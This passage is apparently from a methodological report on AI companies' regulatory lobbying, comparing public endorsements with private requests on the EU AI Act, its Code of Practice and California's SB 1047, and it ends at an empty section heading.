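The European Union's Parliament, Council and Commission share a Transparency Register. An organisation's entry gives its approximate annual spending on lobbying, the EU laws it is trying to influence and the associations it belongs to. Commissioners, senior officials and members of the European Parliament also publish details of their meetings with lobbyists. The details usually include the date, the organisation and a subject, which may be as brief as "artificial intelligence".

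Meeting records are good evidence of access. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) cites research on an earlier EU technology law, which found that large firms get repeated meetings with commissioners while smaller associations often see junior officials or nobody. But a company that had ten meetings may have used them to ask for a stronger law or a weaker one. Lobbying of national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, is harder to trace because each country has its own disclosure rules.

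Freedom-of-information requests can produce the papers and emails that companies sent to officials, which the registers lack. EU citizens and residents can request documents from the EU institutions, and one such release revealed a paper on the AI Act that OpenAI had sent to officials. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so researchers can't use it to get a company's letter to a senator. Officials may also black out passages or refuse a request, and they often answer after the vote.

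Released documents can also skew comparisons between companies. Journalists tend to request documents about famous companies, so more of those companies' private lobbying is on the record. If a coder has a confidential OpenAI paper and nothing similar from Google, OpenAI may look more inconsistent only because somebody asked for its paper. Ideally, one request would cover every company in the comparison. Where that isn't possible, the coder should note which conclusions depend on a released document and check whether they hold without it.

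### Public comments

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before issuing a rule, and they also request comments when gathering ideas. A company's comment is dated, signed and often long enough to contain specific requests. Its main limitation is that it covers what the company wants from that agency, which may have little to do with a bill in Congress or a state legislature.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence commenters supply. They identified 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and requested 146 comments that the agencies had not published. After removing duplicates, mass-campaign letters and anything under two pages, they were left with 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by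 hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of business comments cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups, although Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to rely unusually heavily on their own work. A few organisations of several kinds did most of the self-citing.

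These findings count against one theory, that companies win over regulators by overwhelming agencies with technical information nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues also argue that the low rate of citation conflicts with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That criticism may be too strong, because a citation count misses any tests of its own that a developer describes without citing anything, and the business category includes many firms that don't develop AI models.

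Tran and colleagues did not code whether commenters supported or opposed a proposal, so their results can't show whether companies lobbied against rules they had endorsed. They did find that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. They suggest that firms and associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. If so, a coder who reads only a company's own comment may miss the most detailed objections made on its behalf.

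### When a trade association opposes a bill

A company can stay silent or neutral on a bill while an association it helps fund tries to defeat it. Membership in such associations is common. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI and Apple are partners of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group. Tanglis and O'Grady list OpenAI and Anthropic among the members of the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to contact the White House in 2025. They also found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI that year, more than any company.

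Some researchers add the associations' spending to the companies' own. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the combined spending of 11 technology companies and their associations at about $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. This is a reasonable measure of the industry's total effort, but it doesn't show whether a particular member agreed with what its association did.

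It is unfair for a coder either to ignore an association's opposition or to attribute it to every member. Ignoring it means companies can avoid a bad record by letting associations do their lobbying. Attributing it to every member holds a company responsible for positions it may have argued against internally, and makes companies that join many associations look worse than those that join few.

A better rule is to attribute an association's opposition to a company only if the company signed the association's letter, sent someone to speak for the association on the bill, or publicly endorsed the association's position. Otherwise, the coder records the association's opposition in a separate column and enters the company's own position as follows.

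| What the company itself did | Main count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the association's opposition | Opposed | Opposed |
| Took a different position of its own, for or against | Its own position | Its own position |
| Said that it was neutral | Neutral | Opposed |
| Said nothing | Unknown, left out | Opposed |

The second count shows how much the result depends on how silent and neutral members are counted. Suppose five companies belong to an association that opposes a bill. Two of them also oppose it in their own names, one supports it, and two say nothing. In the main count, two of the three companies with known positions opposed the bill, or 67 per cent. The second count treats the two silent companies as opponents too, which makes it four out of five, or 80 per cent. If a conclusion holds in both counts, attribution doesn't matter much, but if it holds only in the second,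 it depends on an assumption about what the silent companies wanted.

Under this rule, TechNet's opposition to SB 1047 does not change the entry for Anthropic, which had sent its own "support if amended" letter. The coder would still note the conflict and whether Anthropic publicly distanced itself from TechNet's position.

The coder also has to confirm that the company was a member when the association took its position, because today's membership list may not match the 2024 list. A company that belongs to three associations opposing the same bill still counts as one company. The coder should record an association's "oppose unless amended" letter under that label, because the association may be asking for the same changes as a member company that says it supports the bill.

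The main objection to the rule is that it rewards silence, at least in the main count. A company that disagrees with its association can say so publicly, so a critic could fairly treat silence as agreement. But a company may keep quiet because the bill hardly affects it, or because it needs the association's help on something else. Silence is therefore some evidence of opposition to the bill, but weaker evidence than a letter.

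### Whether public submissions are a guide to sincerity

Even a complete set of letters would show only what organisations chose to write. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared what respondents wrote about AI with their answers to a questionnaire. The data came from the European Commission's consultations on AI regulation between February 2020 and April 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both free text and answers to survey questions about concern for safety, concern for rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions.

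They had a language model read each text and score it from 0 to 5 on the same three matters. The model gave almost identical scores each time they repeated the exercise, but its scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explanations and 0.18 for rights.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then put both scores on a common scale with an average of zero and calculated each respondent's gap by subtracting the survey score from the text score. A positive gap means that the respondent expressed more concern in the text than in the survey, relative to everyone else. The 38 business associations had an average gap of +1.00 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.33), while the 15 public authorities had an average of −0.70. Academics and non-governmental organisations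 were slightly below zero, but their results were compatible with no gap.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that business associations exaggerate their concern about AI in public, and their study's design gives them good reason not to. The model scored whether a text discussed a risk, while the survey asked how worried the respondent was. An association could get a high text score by discussing a risk at length and then arguing that existing law already covered it. Instructing the model to predict the survey answers instead barely improved the match, with correlations still between 0.05 and 0.16. Differences in expertise, or in what people expect a formal submission to contain, could also explain the gap between text scores and survey answers.

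Respondents gave both the text and the survey answers to the Commission, and both are public, so the survey doesn't record private beliefs either. An insincere association could have slanted either or both. Some evidence also suggests that the survey answers were coherent even where the gap was largest. In the third of respondents with the largest gaps, those who reported high concern about safety also supported explanations more, by about 1.2 points. The difference was almost the same in the third with the most negative gaps.

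The study therefore shows that the level of concern in a respondent's submission is a poor guide to the level it reports elsewhere. It doesn't show which of the two is sincere, and it doesn't measure lobbying. The large gap is for business associations as a group, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google meant what it said. The consultations also closed before ChatGPT existed and before the EU debated most of its rules for general-purpose models.

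The practical lesson for coders is to record what an organisation asks a lawmaker to do rather than how worried it sounds. A request to delete an audit requirement is the same request whether it follows a page about catastrophic risk or a page about innovation. The study is also a reason for caution when using a language model to code the letters. A model may repeat the same mistake on all five runs, so someone still has to check a sample of its work against the letters even when its answers are consistent.

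## The EU AI Act: support for the goal, opposition to the duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and companies lobbied on it until it became law in 2024. Freedom-of-information requests have made public several of the papers they sent to officials. Researchers can therefore compare some companies' exact requests with their public statements at the time, although the papers come from only a few large firms.

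### Why it mattered what counted as "high risk"

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and placed almost no requirements on most systems, such as spam filters. In between was a "high risk" category for uses such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Suppliers would have to put these systems through a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements, before selling them. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high risk.

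Sorting AI systems by use left it unclear how to treat a model with no particular use. Customers could use OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to summarise a novel or rank job applicants. The Commission initially left such general-purpose systems out because it meant to regulate only high-risk uses. But the Council added them to its draft in November 2021, and France proposed requirements for them while it chaired the Council in 2022.

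If the model itself counted as high risk, its developer would have to meet the strict requirements even if most customers used it to summarise novels. Counting only the use would instead put the requirements on whoever turned the model into a tool for ranking applicants. Developers such as Google and OpenAI had an obvious interest in this second approach.

### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

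In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the Act. Perrigo (2023) made it public the following June in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI began by applauding the EU for attempting such a law and predicted that the Act would be "a key mechanism" for making AI tools safe. It then asked for four changes.

OpenAI's most important proposal concerned general-purpose systems. The Council's draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions to customers, but withdrew the exemption if the developer had "sufficient reasons" to think that customers might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI argued that this would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye", since a company that studied misuse would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption. It proposed replacing that clause with a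 requirement that exempt developers periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it. OpenAI also said that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself".

The second request was to drop an amendment proposed in the European Parliament that would have classed systems as high risk if they generated text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI feared that the amendment would cover GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E merely because they could produce misleading content. It suggested relying on the Act's separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content, which lawmakers could strengthen if necessary.

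OpenAI also wanted developers to be able to make safety improvements without a new conformity assessment each time. Under its proposal, if an update harmed people's health, safety or rights, the developer would have to withdraw it and have the system assessed before trying again. OpenAI also asked the EU to narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment to systems that make or heavily influence decisions about people. It accepted that a system for choosing whom to hire belonged there, but not one that helped an employer write a job description. In the same passage, it asked for a faster way to add new high-risk uses to the list, which would have made the Act stricter.

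These are conditions on scope and content, and the EU could have met all of them by redrafting the Act. The white paper resembles a "support if amended" letter, except that OpenAI never said it would withhold support if lawmakers refused the changes.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. He said the company boasted about its safety practices but refused when lawmakers wanted to make them a legal minimum. His criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI's first proposal would have written two such practices into the law. But that minimum would have been far lower than the high-risk requirements, and OpenAI's wording did not provide for an outside assessment.

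OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked it for an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it had commented on the draft Act as it stood then. The company said that the Act had "evolved substantially" since, and that OpenAI still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

### Did the white paper change the law?

Three of the four requests resemble changes in the text that the Parliament approved in June 2023. That text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it placed lighter duties on "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted material. The bill no longer contained the amendment on text that could pass for human writing. Leufer said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much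 meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo reported no match for the remaining request, which concerned safety updates.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said, "They got what they asked for." That fairly describes those three changes, but it doesn't show that lawmakers made them because OpenAI asked. The text was also only the Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council and the Commission, so it could still change.

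Many organisations made the same main argument as OpenAI, some of them earlier. Google sent the Commission a paper with that argument in July 2022. The think tank Brookings (2022) criticised the Council's plan in August. The US government also warned against putting the Act's risk-management duties on every developer of general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). By a deadline in June, three months before the white paper, liberal and conservative groups in the Parliament had tabled amendments to exempt general-purpose systems from most or all of the requirements.

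Some evidence suggests that the industry as a whole influenced the Parliament. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, more than in any other, and the Parliament then settled on the lighter duties. But right-wing members also resisted the negotiators' proposal, and one said it would make many harmless activities high risk. These members might have objected whatever the companies told them.

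Showing that OpenAI's request changed the text would require more specific evidence, such as an official's account of why a clause changed or a draft that reproduced OpenAI's distinctive wording. The coder can record OpenAI's conduct as lobbying without that evidence, because a request is lobbying whether or not it succeeds.

### The endorsement came after the lobbying

Perrigo contrasted the white paper with Altman's calls for global regulation during a tour of world capitals in 2023. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman testified to the Senate, so it can't show that OpenAI endorsed regulation and then lobbied against it. The company's private and public positions may have been inconsistent, or its view may have changed after ChatGPT's release. The two positions may also be compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for systems much more powerful than GPT-3.

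The white paper's own praise for the Act doesn't count as an earlier endorsement, because it came in the same document as the requests.

A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, cites Perrigo's article but misdates OpenAI's lobbying to 2023. Anyone who relied on the table could wrongly count the white paper as a reversal.

Later in May 2023, after the testimony, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The remark put pressure on lawmakers while they were still negotiating, so it counts as lobbying, but it is weak evidence of a reversal. The warning applied only if OpenAI could not comply, and it was not a request to remove any particular duty. An OpenAI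 spokesperson told TIME that the company supported the separate category for foundation models.

The final negotiations, which ran through the second half of 2023, would be a better test, but the company papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from that period are from Google, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI's requests in those months should therefore be coded as unknown. Anthropic's should be too, because the Future of Life Institute found no public information about Anthropic's conduct on the Act.

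### Google and Microsoft: regulate the use, not the model

Google and Microsoft are a better test of whether a company's conditions predict its later lobbying, because both stated a clear condition before the final negotiations. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, told a conference in Brussels that the Act needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. Schyns explains that Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapted a general-purpose model to a high-risk task. That autumn Microsoft wrote an open letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, saying that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI.

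This condition concerns the law's scope, and the EU could clearly meet it, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had largely done so. Google and Microsoft were mostly asking lawmakers to keep the original design.

They argued that a developer can't assess the risks of a use it doesn't know about. Microsoft wrote in its letter that "without knowing the purpose" of a tool, a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements. Schyns objects that the condition would protect the few large companies that build general-purpose models and leave smaller firms responsible for systems they didn't make. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who leads an association of small European technology firms, said that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign a letter against the general-purpose rules. His association advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms.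 These objections are about whether the condition was a good one, not whether the companies kept to it.

The table compares the condition with requests that Google and Microsoft made during the final negotiations, as Corporate Europe Observatory reported them.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Could an observer have expected it from the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models, and only when someone deploys them for a high-risk use | Google | Yes |
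| Reject a stricter tier of duties for the most advanced models | Google | Yes |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Both | Yes, because the duty fell on the model's developer |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly; Microsoft now accepted some duties on developers |
| Remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models | Microsoft | Partly; this would lighten a duty on developers without removing it |
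| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video (Microsoft) or deepfakes (Google) | Both | No |
| Let suppliers decide internally whether a system in a high-risk category is really risky | Microsoft | No |

Google's condition predicted its requests about foundation models well. The company compared the proposed tier to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it, much the same argument it had made in 2022.

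On 13 October 2023, Microsoft told member states that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models". Four days later, the public learned that negotiators were considering special duties for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge and had adjusted its position to suit. The timing supports that conclusion, but Microsoft's new request was also close to its public position, since its policy paper of May 2023 had already proposed licensing highly capable models.

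Microsoft's request about independent experts is harder to reconcile with its public statements. It proposed its licensing plan before the final negotiations, and Brad Smith backed an independent oversight body in his Senate testimony that September. During those negotiations, Microsoft asked European governments to remove independent experts from the foundation-model rules, describing its aim as "feasible requirements". Its American proposals covered only highly capable models, while the Parliament's duties applied to foundation models generally. The two positions are therefore consistent if Microsoft objected to outside experts only for less capable models. A coder should record this as a possible contradiction, the closest the released papers come to an endorsement followed by opposition.

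The table's last row is also awkward for Microsoft. The Parliament's text let a supplier opt out of the high-risk rules by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant harm. Microsoft supported the opt-out but wanted to replace the notice with an internal assessment, available to the authorities on request because, it argued, they lacked the resources to handle notices. That may have been true, but Microsoft had wanted the Act to concentrate on risky uses, and it was now asking for lighter supervision of how suppliers decided which uses were risky. The Parliament's legal service criticised a similar opt-out proposed by the Commission because it left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves.

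The papers show that Google and Microsoft both tried to narrow the duties considerably but left room for some rules on the most capable models. This supports a weaker claim than the one in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, which says that technology companies called for regulation in public while fiercely resisting "any form of regulation of foundation models" in private.

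They also lost some of these arguments. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules now in force require developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Google had asked negotiators to reject a separate tier for advanced models, but the Act includes one.

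### The campaign by European companies

European companies also fought the foundation-model rules. In June 2023, about 150 executives warned in an open letter that the Parliament's text would impose "disproportionate compliance costs" and liability risks. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral AI and former French digital minister, helped start the letter. Mistral was a French start-up founded that spring. O wrote separately that the rules would effectively ban European large language models. By November, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly opposing any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting.

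The record should list Cédric O's campaign alongside Mistral, as it would a trade association's, but not as the company's own position. The evidence about Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, is even weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as one of the firms behind Germany's hopes for a European AI industry, but quotes no request from the company.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports no earlier appeal for regulation from either company, which makes them useful for comparison. If Mistral did oppose the rules, that would suggest that developers fought the foundation-model duties whether or not they had previously endorsed regulation. But this is weak evidence about the base rate of opposition, because it comes from only one or two start-ups and there is no firm record of their positions.

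### What businesses said before the Act existed

A 2020 consultation solves part of the timing problem, because the Commission held it a year before proposing the Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 responses to it from organisations with a presence in the EU, including 201 from companies or business associations.

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six ratings to measure how strict a law each respondent wanted, then used regression models to estimate the average for each group. The estimated average was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for non-governmental organisations and 4.76 for others,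 such as trade unions and public authorities. Businesses wanted a somewhat laxer law than the other groups, but still rated compulsory rules as important.

Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the theory that organisations with more to gain from AI put more weight on innovation, but it could have other causes.

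The six questions did not settle who should carry out the duties, so high ratings did not necessarily mean that the industry would accept most of the Act. A company could give human oversight a 5 in 2020 and argue two years later, without contradicting itself, that the firm using a model should provide it. The written comments were sometimes more informative. DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, asked in 2020 for a law that would "avoid burdensome requirements" on companies serving world markets. In 2022, it and other associations argued that developers of general-purpose models should not bear duties that belonged elsewhere in the supply chain.

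Tallberg and colleagues can't show whether individual companies reversed their positions, because they report averages for groups. They also warn against generalising beyond the organisations that chose to take part. The ratings, like the survey answers that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina studied, are public statements rather than private views.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act left many details of the duties on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, but a company that refuses must still comply and show it some other way.

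The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. A company could consistently accept the Act and refuse the Code, but Meta had also objected to much of the Act. In 2023 it gave member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles and subarticles, and reasons for each change.

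xAI gave a more specific explanation, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This is a content condition, and xAI acted on it by signing the part it supported.

Companies' warnings before the Code was final did not always predict whether they would sign it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. Meta refused to sign, but Google signed. Google may have done so because the final text was more acceptable. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites research finding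 that successive drafts weakened the Code until its protections for human rights were optional. If Google's doubts were about provisions that the drafters changed, its signature would show that its conditions had been met, but checking this would require Google's comments on each draft.

Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company supports the duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The incentive to sign grew in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules. It can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that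 had opposed every duty could therefore still have good reason to sign. Signing can also help a company lobby elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, later cited the Code in its lobbying in California.

### Lobbying before the high-risk duties were postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties on some high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

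Companies had argued that they could not comply without clearer standards and guidance, according to a Reuters report relayed by HackerNoon. The Commission also cited unfinished technical standards, according to EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*. The companies' condition depends on when the standards are finished, but the new law sets fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies could ask for another delay without changing their position.

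Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposals with the industry's earlier requests. According to a summary by The Good Lobby (2026), which also campaigns on lobbying, seven of eight major changes closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The eight changes also concern privacy and data protection laws, so the figure doesn't measure success on the AI Act alone. As with the comparison between OpenAI's white paper and the Parliament's text, lawmakers may have agreed with the companies for their own reasons. The missing standards, for example, were a practical problem for everyone.

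A position attributed to "Big Tech" also doesn't show what any one company wanted. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond to the two groups' allegations, but an invitation isn't evidence of what any of them requested. A company's entry stays "unknown" without a submission, letter or meeting record in which it asks for the delay.

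Rojas (2026) reported in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* that the technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, 55 per cent more than in 2021, but that total doesn't show whether companies that endorsed AI regulation later lobbied against it.

The missing entries matter most for Google and Microsoft. In 2022 they wanted the Act to regulate high-risk uses instead of general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule and postponed the duties on high-risk uses. If either company asked for that postponement, it added a timing condition to the kind of rules it had wanted in the Act. The lack of standards would be a reasonable explanation for the request, but nobody could have predicted the request from the company's original condition.

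## California's SB 1047: a list of amendments compared with an appeal to Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a letter about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the California legislature's final votes. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the newly amended bill probably did more good than harm. OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Wiener, that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models. Both companies had previously asked for AI regulation, but they attached different types of condition to this bill. The evidence is better than for the EU AI Act because both letters are public, as is the bill's text before and after the amendments.

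### What the bill required in July 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators rewrote it several times. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Most of the safeguards applied only if they could not. By July, every developer above the bill's threshold had the same duties.

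As it stood on 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. No existing model had reached that threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

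Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to assess the model before release and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, it would have to hire an outside auditor every year.

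A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols and issue guidance that developers had to consider. Each year a senior executive would certify to the Division, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

The state's Attorney General could seek fines for violations from 2026, even if they had harmed nobody. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing could be fined $10 million and then $30 million. Orders to shut down or delete a model required actual harm or an imminent threat.

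The bill also protected whistleblowers, made cloud providers identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and made developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

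### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, taking a "support if amended" position. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but it supported what it called the "safety core", the idea that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

Anthropic objected mainly to letting the state enforce safety rules before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's own safety plan was less than a year old, and its leaders found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, even though they had spent months drafting it. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models would know even less.

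Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety plan but decide for themselves what to put in it. The state could act before harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

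Anthropic listed six main changes to SB 1047, with the numbers of several sections to delete, and nine that it called minor. It committed to supporting the bill if lawmakers made all of them. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. These are content and enforcement conditions, and the legislature could have met all of them by redrafting the bill.

### What it got

Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. Among other changes, they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, as the bill's sponsors explained in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares eight of Anthropic's requests with the July text and with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed on 28 and 29 August.

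| Anthropic's request | Bill in July | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End broad pre-harm enforcement | Fines for violations with or without harm | Most fines on developers require harm or an imminent risk, but court orders do not | Partly met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division issues guidance and reviews certificates | Division gone; an existing agency issues guidance and binding rules for audits, which a nine-member board must approve | Partly met |
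| Drop customer checks for cloud providers | Required | Required | Unmet |
| Drop uniform pricing | Required | Removed | Met |
| Limit whistleblower rules to false statements and breaches of the safety plan | Also cover reports of unreasonable risk where nobody has broken a law | Still cover such reports | Unmet |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Unmet |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count in judging "reasonable care" | Considered only in jury instructions that the Division would propose | Listed as a relevant factor | Met |
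| Remove references to perjury | Certificate signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without that penalty | Met |

Lawmakers fully met three of these requests, partly met two and left three unmet. The count is only a rough guide, because Anthropic cared far more about the limits on enforcement than about the pricing rule.

The second request is better coded as "partly met" than as "met". A coder could reasonably choose "met" because the final bill removed the Division, but Anthropic had also objected to an agency's power to set standards, and the bill left some of that power with the Government Operations Agency. The bill also listed nine things that a safety protocol had to contain, although Anthropic had wanted developers to choose the contents.

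Legislators removed most fines for violations that had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk. But they also removed the July text's limit on court orders, so the Attorney General could ask a court to stop any violation before it did damage. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, which was true of suits for most fines but not of suits for court orders.

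Legislators also made the bill stricter on audits. They moved the starting date up from 2028 to 2026 and told the Government Operations Agency to write binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic had not asked for any change to audits in July, but it listed them among its concerns in August, mostly in response to the new binding requirements. Adding a condition after lawmakers have met the earlier ones can be a sign of bad faith, but less so when the condition responds to a change in the bill.

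Lawmakers might have made some of the changes even without Anthropic's letter. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, Wiener told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator in July that he was open to abolishing the Division. More than 130 start-up founders had also signed a letter attacking the perjury provision.

### Did Anthropic support the amended bill?

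In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, set out the arguments on each side without asking Newsom to sign or veto the bill.

Observers disagreed on whether Anthropic's position amounted to support. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) called it "cautious support", and CalMatters (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. So did the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous sources who favoured the bill. But Silicon Republic named Anthropic among the companies that had opposed it, and the journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic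 were "pushing against the bill".

Matthews's description fits the July letter reasonably well, because Anthropic was then withholding its support and asking for large cuts. It doesn't fit the August letter, but "support" is too strong for a company that would not formally endorse the bill. The most accurate entry is "no formal position, leaning in favour", and anyone who counts this case should check whether treating it as support changes the result.

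Anthropic kept to its July letter, which was easy because the letter left it free to take any position if lawmakers accepted only some of its fifteen proposed changes. Lawmakers rarely accept every change on a list that long, so the letter was a weak predictor of Anthropic's final position.

The list was a much better guide to Anthropic's remaining objections. In August, Anthropic complained about customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, all of which it had asked lawmakers to change in July. Its view of the bill also improved as the bill moved towards its requests. If the conditions had been a pretext, the unmet ones would have given Anthropic an easy reason to keep opposing the bill.

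### Constructive drafting, or a weaker bill?

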